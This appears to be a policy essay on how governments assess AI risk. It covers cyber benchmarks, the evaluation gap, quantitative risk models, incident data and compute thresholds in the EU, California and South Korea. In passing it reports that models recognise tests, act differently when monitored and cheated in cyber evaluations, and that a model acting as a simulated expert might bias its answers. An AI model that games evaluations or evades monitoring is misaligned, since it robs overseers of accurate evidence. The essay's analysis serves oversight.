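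For exploitation, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview. Several of the benchmarks were also close to saturated, with both models scoring near the maximum, and a saturated test can't measure differences in ability even if its scores are reliable.

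No comparable benchmark existed for finding flaws, so Epoch AI looked at records from 21 organisations. The number of serious flaws they reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model. These figures come from outside the test, as external validity requires, but it is impossible to tell from them whether the rise came from a better model or from more searching, because Anthropic had also offered those companies up to $100 million of free use. If a company spends three times as much on searching and finds the same number of flaws per dollar, its count triples without any improvement in the model.

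Individual reports disagreed too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that the gain in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear, and that the model's advantage probably lay more in fewer false alarms and more accurate identification of serious flaws.

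Even a clear rise would not have measured harm, since these organisations were looking for flaws to repair. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, complained in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that policymakers' reaction had gone beyond what anyone knew about "how those capabilities will translate in the field". Epoch AI, however, expected that if such models became widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

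### The evaluation gap

Researchers call the difference between a model's test results and its effects in use the evaluation gap. In biology, beginners achieved less than test results had suggested. Tests can also understate a model's effects, because most limit how much computing it may use on a task, and criminals with enough money can exceed that limit. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit changes the measured capability and even how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

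Leaving out a single feature, such as defenders, can make a test overstate how often an attack would succeed in practice. AISI noted that its earlier ranges did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 30 steps and a model always succeeds if nobody interrupts it, so it gets a perfect score on a range without defenders. If a security team has a 1% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, the model succeeds 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of the time. If the chance is 5% per step, the success rate falls to 21%, and at 10% it falls to 4%.

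Part of the gap comes from testing one thing and releasing another. In 2026, Singapore's AI Safety Institute distinguished between testing a model, which is the trained network, and testing a system, which also includes the filters, tools, access rules and monitoring that the developer puts around it. On the Zero Energy range, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI says it then released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want more help with security work. The range result therefore does not show what a member of the public can do with the product.

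A regulator needs tests of both the model without safeguards and the system as sold. The first is relevant if somebody steals the model or finds a way around its filters, and the second if the concern is ordinary customers. A system test goes out of date more easily, since a developer can change a filter or connect a new tool without retraining the model. Such changes can increase danger as well as reduce it. Hong and colleagues caution that their biology results may not hold for models with easier interfaces or links to automated laboratory equipment.

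Testers also have less time to close the gap. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that evaluators were struggling with the pace of development and the cost of computing, and that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, but it lost most of its ability to distinguish between the strongest models the first time AISI used it.

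### Models that recognise a test

External validity also assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, but models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The assumption was already doubtful by April 2026, when AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI has also found models that sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are being monitored.

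The effect could make a model's behaviour look better or worse in a test than it would be in use. A model might behave well because it expects to be graded, then behave badly once it is in use. It might also behave badly in the test because it believes nothing there is real. Anthropic faced the second possibility in its simulated break-ins, where the newer models had recognised the simulation. This problem affects propensity tests most, because they are meant to show what a model would choose to do when the consequences are real.

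Monitoring models in use could compensate for tests that models recognise, but monitoring is becoming harder too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch an AI system doing something undesirable. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes from pre-release tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A government therefore cannot assume that monitoring after release will catch what the tests missed.

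### Can tests support regulation if they do not predict harm?

Critics of regulation can build an argument from these weaknesses:

1. A government should restrict an AI system only if it has evidence that the system is likely to cause harm in actual use.
2. A test shows what a model does under artificial conditions.
3. Results under artificial conditions do not reliably predict harm in actual use.
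4. Therefore tests cannot justify restricting an AI system.

The second premise is true of every test described here, including the laboratory trial. The third also has good support, at least for precise predictions. Experts who knew the benchmark scores overestimated what beginners would achieve in the laboratory, and nobody knows how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against a network with a competent security team. But even if all three premises are true, they imply only that a test is not enough by itself. A government can combine test results with evidence about attackers, defences and past incidents, as researchers do when they try to turn scores into probabilities of harm.

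The first premise is easier to dispute. Governments regulate the storage of explosives because of what explosives can do, without first estimating the chance of an accident at each warehouse. By this reasoning, a government can justifiably require precautions once a hazard has been demonstrated, and needs stronger evidence only for stronger measures. Someone who thinks early restrictions on AI would be very damaging will want evidence of likely harm before accepting any of them. Better tests would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the burden of proof.

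Another reply accepts the evaluation gap but holds that a test can show that a model is dangerous even if it cannot show that a model is safe. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it can do so under those conditions, but failure may be due to a poor prompt, too little time or a reason to hold back. AISI therefore calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling".

Bayes' rule shows how much more informative a pass can be than a failure. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can break into modestly defended networks. The test passes 70% of the models that have this ability, because poor elicitation hides it in the rest, and mistakenly passes 2% of those that lack it. After a pass, the probability that the model has the ability is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.01), or 97%. After a failure, it is still 0.15/(0.15 + 0.49), or 23%, so a failure gives little reassurance.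 If capable models could recognise the test and usually held back, so that only 10% of them passed, a pass would still raise the probability to 83%, but a failure would lower it only to 48%.

The reply holds only if false passes are rare. A model that reaches the goal by a shortcut in the test environment may lack the skill the test was meant to measure, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If 20% of incapable models passed in the first example, a pass would raise the probability to 78% instead of 97%. So testers have to examine how a model reached the goal before they report a pass.

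Even a genuine pass proves danger only where the test's favourable conditions also exist outside it. In the case of Zero Energy, some targets plausibly offer those conditions. Many small organisations have nobody watching for intruders, an attacker may already have a foothold in a network, and a thief who copied a model would not be bound by its developer's filters. The result is a good reason to require strong protection against theft and misuse of such models, and to warn organisations with weak defences, but it does not reliably predict what would happen at a bank with a full security team.

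The critics' argument is stronger against a company that wants lighter duties because its model failed a capability test. The company would have to show that the testers tried hard to draw out the model's full ability, that the model did not hold back, and that real users would not have better tools or larger budgets than the testers. Hong and colleagues' trial could not justify such an exemption for a current model, because models have changed since then and the trial's main comparison did not rule out a substantial effect even for the older ones.

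## Estimating the probability and severity of harm

A regulator who knows that an AI model can break into a company's network does not yet know how many break-ins will follow or what they will cost. To estimate this, analysts build a risk model, which is an explicit chain of steps from a hazard to a harm, with a probability or quantity for each step. Nuclear engineers have estimated the risk of accidents in this way since the 1970s. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into building scenarios and estimating how likely and how harmful they are. It argues that both are necessary, because estimates made without scenarios give an incomplete picture of the risk, and people need estimates to weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it.

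### Building a risk model

Nobody can model every possible harm at once, so analysts begin by choosing a scenario. Murray and colleagues define a scenario by its attacker, target and method of attack. For example, criminal groups might try to take control of the pumps at regional water companies and demand a ransom. The analysts then list the steps that must all succeed for the harm to occur. In a much simplified version, the attackers must get into a company's office network and then get from there to the pumps.

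Next, the analysts estimate each quantity for a world without AI. Suppose they use police records and security firms' reports to estimate 20 attempts a year, a 10% chance of getting into the office network, and a 5% chance of then reaching the pumps. That gives 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. If a successful attack costs $100 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year. The 5% has to be the chance for attackers who are already inside the office network. They are probably more skilled than average, so an estimate for the average attacker would be too low.

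To account for AI, the analysts then pick a relevant test for each step, such as a hacking benchmark, and ask experts how the step's probability would change if attackers had a model with a given score. This is expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements where data is scarce. In the version Murray and colleagues use, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. The experts explain their reasoning, discuss their disagreements in a workshop, and then each make a second estimate alone.

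Making these estimates takes a lot of expert time. The SaferAI team approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten uncertain factors at five levels of AI capability. The human experts therefore assessed only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the team prompted a language model to play five different cybersecurity experts.

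Finally, a computer combines the estimates by simulation. It draws a value for each factor at random from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and records the resulting yearly loss. After 100,000 repetitions, the analysts can report the loss that 5% of the results exceed, or the share of results above $1 billion.

The shape of each range affects the estimate of expected harm. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the SaferAI team used a distribution whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely value (the best guess) and *b* the highest possible value. If an expert's values are 5, 20 and 80 attempts, the mean is 27.5, which is higher than the best guess because the range extends much further above 20 than below it. Multiplying best guesses therefore often understates the expected harm.

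### When the errors move together

Suppose each of the three numbers multiplied to get 0.1 successful attacks a year could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out. Their logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the combined error is a factor of 3 to the power √3, or about 6.7, and the result ranges from about 0.015 to 0.67 attacks a year. If the errors all go in the same direction, the combined error is a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the result ranges from about 0.004 to 2.7 attacks a year.

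In AI risk models, the errors are probably correlated to some extent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, points out that an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Most current risk models still treat their factors as independent, partly because accounting for correlations takes so much work. Five factors have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten factors have 45.

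Experts' attitudes can also make the errors in different steps related, since someone who thinks AI is overrated will tend to give low estimates for every step. The SaferAI team allowed for this by drawing all the values in each simulated result from the same expert, which kept that expert's high or low estimates together.

Correlation between the errors raises the expected harm as well as widening the range. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, and the threefold ranges cover 95% of it, the median is 0.1 attacks a year whether or not the errors are correlated. But the mean is 0.16 if they are independent and 0.41 if they are perfectly correlated. At $100 million per attack, that raises the expected loss from $16 million to $41 million a year, even though the experts' individual estimates are the same.

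Severity is often harder to estimate than probability, because a few extreme events can account for most of the damage. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and the remaining one costs $1 billion, the average cost is about $11 million. An analyst with records of 50 such attacks would have a 60% chance of seeing no billion-dollar case, and would then put the average at $1 million. The SaferAI team says its experts found extreme outcomes hard to judge, and suggests modelling them separately. A government may care more about the chance of exceeding some level of damage than about the average. California's law on frontier models, for example, defines catastrophic risk in terms of single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

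### A published estimate for ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* contains the fullest published example, a model of ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. In these attacks, criminals copy a company's data, lock the originals and demand payment. In the model's baseline without AI, 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage. Multiplying these gives total damage of about $102 million a year.

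The inputs are partly data and partly guesswork. To estimate the number of groups, the team started with an estimated 700 gangs and individuals who use rented ransomware. It then multiplied by a series of fractions, such as the share organised in groups of about ten and the share that attack companies of this size, to arrive at 10 groups. For the number of attempts, three different lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400, and the team settled on 200.

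| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, without AI | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year, without AI | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack, without AI | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |
| Total yearly loss, with the best AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Total yearly loss, with AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

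The top of the range for the AI of October 2025 is about 200 times the bottom. The range is also out of date, because several hacking benchmarks were close to saturated by June 2026, according to Epoch AI. The last row may therefore be the better guide to the present. The most likely loss with AI, $103 million, is not comparable with the $102 million without it, because the first figure is the peak of a simulated distribution and the second is a simple product of best guesses. That they are almost the same does not show that AI made no difference.

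Both rows of losses come from the simulated experts. The human experts assessed the same scenario and expected much larger increases, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed on the probability that a step would succeed, differing by under 6% on average. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of criminal groups, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline for attackers without AI and gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of it.

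Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Human experts can overestimate what AI adds, as they did before the laboratory trial with beginners. With simulated experts, the concern is that governments would be using language models to judge the dangers of language models. Jackson and colleagues warn that a more capable model might recognise that it was being used this way and give biased answers.

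In two of the model's nine scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell when attackers got the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts partly explained this by saying that current AI tools would hinder attackers. But they had also replaced lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowers the mean even if nobody's best guess changes. In the earlier example, replacing a range of 5, 20 and 80 attempts with 15, 20 and 25 reduces the mean from 27.5 to 20. A regulator who saw only the totals might conclude that AI had made these attacks less dangerous.

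The SaferAI team checked one part of its baseline against outside data. It scaled up the ransoms in its model to cover the whole ransomware industry and got about $600 million a year, compared with an independent estimate of $813 million for 2024. The two figures are fairly close, but the check can't detect errors that cancel out, such as too many groups making too few attempts. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures and thinks they are more useful for comparisons, such as judging which defences to improve first. That seems right, particularly because the model leaves out any new defences that companies adopt in response and assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities.

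### Chains, networks and bands

The SaferAI method follows individual attacks from start to finish. The main alternative, which Jackson and colleagues proposed earlier in 2026, is a Bayesian network designed to show whether a risk has crossed a threshold that matters to a government. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each effect has a table giving its probability under every combination of its causes.

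A small Bayesian network for the water companies might include two causes of a break-in, whether attackers have a capable AI model (60% likely) and whether the company monitors its network (50% likely). Suppose an attempt to get into the office network succeeds 30% of the time with a capable model and no monitoring, 5% with both, 10% with neither, and 2% with monitoring but no capable model. The overall chance of success is then 12.9%. If a test shows that attackers have a capable model, the overall chance rises to 17.5%. If instead every company starts monitoring, it falls to 3.8%. Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. After a successful break-in, the probability that the attackers had a capable model rises from 60% to 81%.

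Bayesian networks are good at including defences and taking in new evidence, but they need many probabilities. An effect with two yes-or-no causes needs four, while one with ten needs 1,024, and experts would have to supply most of them. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

The two proposals differ less mathematically than they appear to, because the SaferAI team also calculates its results with simple Bayesian networks. They differ more in purpose. A detailed chain shows which step of an attack would be most useful to block, while a broader network is better suited to deciding whether a risk has passed a limit. Jackson and colleagues, who compared the methods, are not neutral, since they include developers of both, but they do not judge either one better. Workshop participants leaned towards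 using several models and comparing their results, as climate scientists do. Two models might produce different estimates of yearly damage but still both show that one safeguard would do more good than another. Such agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same few experts and the same crime statistics.

A third approach, from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues' *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), gives up precise probabilities in favour of broad bands. Assessors first work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. They then place each harm in a likelihood band and a severity level that runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, and combine the two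 on a ten-level scale. According to Murray and colleagues, the suggested formula for likelihood is:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if someone misuses it)

Multiplying invented values of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.02 gives 0.00018, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 if each band covers a factor of ten. An assessor can defend a band like this more easily than a figure with two significant digits, but halving any of the three factors would still move the result into the next band down. A more important advantage is the systematic search, which may turn up harms that an analyst who started with familiar attacks would miss. Murray and colleagues think this search could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

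Analysts cannot yet test a complete risk model, whatever its structure, against the disasters it is meant to predict. They can test parts of it, for instance by comparing an assumed rise in a novice's success rate with the result of an uplift study. They can also vary the inputs to see which ones change the answer. If doubling the assumed number of criminal groups doesn't change which safeguard they prefer, they can choose a safeguard without settling that number.

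### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear power gives some idea of what governments can expect from such models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of severe accidents at American reactors. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees for this purpose. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of cooling, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

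The study split an accident that had never happened at a commercial American plant into smaller failures, for which some data existed, and combined their probabilities into an overall figure. Many engineers had thought this impractical. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a very large pipe, which had until then dominated safety planning.

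In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but believed that the study had greatly understated the margins of error in its accident probabilities. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It criticised the thin data and some of the statistics, and doubted that the analysts had properly accounted for human behaviour and for single causes that disable several systems at once.

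The last of these problems is the same as the problem of correlated errors. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If every failure comes from a flood that reaches both pumps, they fail together once in 100 attempts. When it was unclear how closely failures were linked, the study sometimes used the geometric mean of the two extremes, here 1 in 1,000. That figure is a compromise between two assumptions, and running more simulations would not make it a measurement.

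In January 1979 the Commission accepted the review's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stated that it no longer considered the estimate of overall accident risk reliable. Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. If American reactors had accumulated about 500 reactor-years of operation by then, the study's figure implied a 2.5% chance of at least one core melt. One accident was therefore surprising but not enough to refute the estimate. The accident did fit the study's finding about small leaks and human error, and the Commission later used the method much more widely.

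Rankings of AI dangers may likewise prove useful well before estimates of their absolute probabilities do. But AI risk is harder to analyze than the risk from a reactor, which may run for decades and has a fixed design and parts that engineers can test thousands of times. A general-purpose model can fail or help criminals in ways that nobody has listed, and developers replace their models within months.

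Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. A reactor's designers, for instance, may have to show that it can withstand a specified accident, however unlikely. Developers of today's AI models have little basis for such guarantees, because they train the models instead of designing their inner workings and can't fully explain what the models do.

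### Incident counts as a source of base rates

Insurers estimate the risk of house fires largely from the frequency of past fires, known as the base rate. Governments would like to do the same for AI. Collections such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker record harms that involve AI, but turning their counts into a base rate requires estimating how many incidents went unreported.

Suppose a country records 12 serious AI-assisted attacks in a year. If victims report half of all such attacks, the true number is 24, and if they report a tenth, it is 120. Changes in reporting can also make recorded attacks rise while actual attacks fall. If the true number falls from 120 to 96 while a new law raises the reporting rate from 10% to 25%, the recorded number doubles from 12 to 24. A minister might conclude that the law had failed, or that AI had become twice as dangerous.

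Estimates can also go wrong when a source and a model define the same term differently. One source that the SaferAI team consulted counted 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. Given the team's estimate of the number of criminals involved, that would mean about 160,000 attempts per criminal that year. The source had presumably counted every suspicious email or automated scan. Its figure may be correct under that definition, but it is useless in a model where an attempt means a serious effort to break into a particular company.

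It is also often hard to tell whether an attack involved AI. According to Jackson and colleagues, the common databases of software flaws usually do not record AI's role in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. Analysts are losing their comparison group as well, because once most criminals use AI for some of their work, it is no longer possible to observe how many attacks would happen without it. Analysts may have to rely on experiments instead.

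The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to the AI Office without undue delay. This should improve the data, but the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An attack that a bank stops at the last moment does not meet this definition. Such near misses are much more common than disasters, and reports of them would help analysts estimate the probability of each step toward harm.

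A company can also report only what it knows. A victim may not know that the attacker used AI, and a company that lets people download its model usually cannot see what they do with it. Even with good records, a company may miss an incident, as Anthropic missed a break-in when it first searched its own test logs.

Companies also have reason to hesitate before reporting, because the office that receives their reports can fine them. Participants in the workshop suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith. They cited American aviation, where NASA runs a reporting system because airlines were reluctant to share data with their regulator. Such a system would probably produce more reports of near misses but make it harder to punish the companies involved.

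Analysts can estimate the number of unreported incidents if they have two separate lists. Suppose companies report 20 incidents, a group of journalists finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The journalists' list contains a quarter of the incidents that companies reported. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, the total is 60, of which 30 appear on neither list. This works only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. In practice, companies and journalists both tend to pick up large incidents, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

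Counts of catastrophes are mostly zero, and a short record without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the rule of three, three years without a catastrophe put the 95% upper limit on the rate at about one a year, if the risk stays constant. A longer record gives a tighter limit, but most of it comes from a time when AI was weaker. For example, the absence of a large biological attack over several decades is good evidence about the intentions and difficulties of past attackers, but much weaker evidence about attackers who have the models of 2026.

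### Acting without reliable probabilities

Some researchers conclude that governments should rely less on such estimates. They distinguish risk, where someone can estimate both the likelihood and the severity of a harm, from uncertainty, where nobody can reliably estimate one or both. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, published by the American think tank AEI, applies this distinction to generative AI. It argues that risk management suits older, more predictable software, but that generative AI needs a different kind of regulation because it is built for endless variety and interacts with complicated human systems.

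*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) proposes an alternative based on resilience rather than prediction. Governments would reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far a harm can spread, and keep the ability to change course as they learn more. For example, a hospital with offline copies of its records can recover from a ransomware attack whether such attacks double or increase tenfold. The guide, written with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, is outside advice and does not state any government's policy.

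In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. The framework acknowledges that risks are difficult to measure, in numbers or in words, when people have not defined or understood them well. It adds that being unable to measure a system's risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

Defenders of risk models reply that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts on one. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and would prevent a $2 billion accident. If officials compare only expected costs and reject the safeguard, they are acting as if the chance of the accident were below 0.25% a year. Nobody can challenge that figure if they never write it down. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that it is hard to disprove a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. If a model instead predicts a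 tenfold increase in damage and the damage hardly changes, the model clearly needs revision.

The reply has limits. Rejecting the safeguard implies only that the probability is below 0.25%, and the officials may have had reasons unrelated to expected cost, such as a legal right or a rule against accepting certain dangers at all. Publishing a number can also do harm if people forget how uncertain it is, as happened with the Reactor Safety Study's summary. But the reply is still a good answer to the claim that resilience makes estimates unnecessary. A government with $50 million to spend must still choose between backup systems for hospitals and better monitoring for water companies, and it can't choose sensibly without some view of which harms are more likely or more severe.

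A government can often act on a wide range without settling on one number. Suppose a safeguard would halve the number of successful attacks on water companies, each of which costs $100 million. Assuming independent errors, the range was 0.015 to 0.67 attacks a year, so the safeguard would save between about $0.75 million and $33 million a year. If it costs $500,000 a year, it is worth buying anywhere in that range. If it costs $3 million, the decision depends on the true figure, so better evidence about the attackers would be valuable. If the errors are correlated, the low end of the range falls to about 0.004 attacks a year and the saving to less than $200,000, so even the $500,000 safeguard might not pay for itself. Officials should therefore ask how the analysts dealt with correlated errors before relying on a range.

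## Indirect measures: computing power, prediction error and capability indices

The published estimate for ransomware ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, which is too wide for a law that has to state which models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly turned to indirect measures, which stand in for risk because they are easier to measure. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic debated two alternatives, one based on how well a model predicts text and the other on its combined score across many tests.

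Nuclear and aviation regulators limit the risk itself. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American reactor operators must show that the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The AI laws of the EU, California and South Korea set no such limit, and developers could not yet show that they met one.

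### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For most language models the total is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens used in training. The 6 covers about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, which three governments tested together in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38 followed by 24 zeros.

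The computing power used in training can also be estimated from the hardware. If a company has 20,000 chips and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they reach 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks and 10²⁶ in just under five months. An inspector with access to the company's records can compare its declared figure with its chips, its electricity use and the length of the training run. This is also why compute appeals to people who want states to check one another.

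A company plans a model's size and the amount of training text in advance, so it knows the approximate compute before training ends, and usually before it starts. Evaluators can't run a hacking test until the model exists. Measuring compute also avoids the differences in prompts and grading that caused so much trouble in the joint testing exercises. And because a run of 10²⁵ operations is very expensive, a threshold at that level excludes most small companies and university laboratories.

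Compute can serve as an indirect measure of danger because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. More capable models can usually do more harm, though both tendencies have exceptions.

### The thresholds in force

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and South Korea later adopted the same threshold.

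| Law | Threshold | Duties above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents to the state. Companies with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of some risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
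| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus two other conditions | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life; set up a system for handling safety incidents; submit the results to the science ministry | In force since January 2026, with little use of penalties so far |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold as the technology advances. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU amended the Act in 2026,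 mainly to postpone rules for high-risk systems such as those in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms that the rules for general-purpose models already apply.

California's definition counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks). A developer therefore can't stay below 10²⁶ operations by splitting training into stages and declaring only the first.

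South Korea's threshold is the narrowest. Compute alone never triggers the duties, because the system must also use the most advanced technology available and pose a broad and serious risk to life, physical safety or basic rights. According to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026), the Korean government has concentrated on guidance rather than punishment in the law's first year.

### How the compute measure drifts

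Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better data, training methods and model designs. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold, the difference between the Californian and European thresholds, in about 15 months.

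The EU published its AI Act in July 2024. If efficiency had improved sixfold a year from then until December 2026, a company could now match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in July 2024 by using about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly one seventieth as many. Estimates of this kind are uncertain, but even with a threefold yearly improvement, the company would need only about a fourteenth of the original compute.

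Recent frontier models are evidence of this drift. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report only for models above the threshold, so a company could legally release one of the world's most capable models without one. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway. The EU's lower threshold is more likely to cover such models, but it is hard to say how many without the actual compute figures. The overestimates also suggest that compute is easy to check only with access to a company's records.

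A fixed threshold will also cover too many models over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations, and some of them will train models that are well behind the frontier. These companies will then have to meet duties that the EU designed for the most capable models.

Before updating a computing-power threshold, legislators would have to decide what they want it to track. If they are worried about a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through the production of a virus, the threshold should fall every year as training a model with that ability takes less computing power. If they want to cover whichever models are the most capable at the time, the threshold may have to rise as the leading companies spend more on training.

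### Perplexity and Pachocki's proposal

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it skills such as writing code, solving science problems and behaving as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unfamiliar text at the end of pretraining.

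Suppose the text is "the dog barks", and the model gives the three correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3, or 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which here is exactly 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Because the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, people in the field also call it log-perplexity, and they often use "loss" and "perplexity" loosely for the same thing.

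On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own prediction losses, which developers had almost never done. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in general. He wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. This is one company's proposal to the others, and no government has adopted it.

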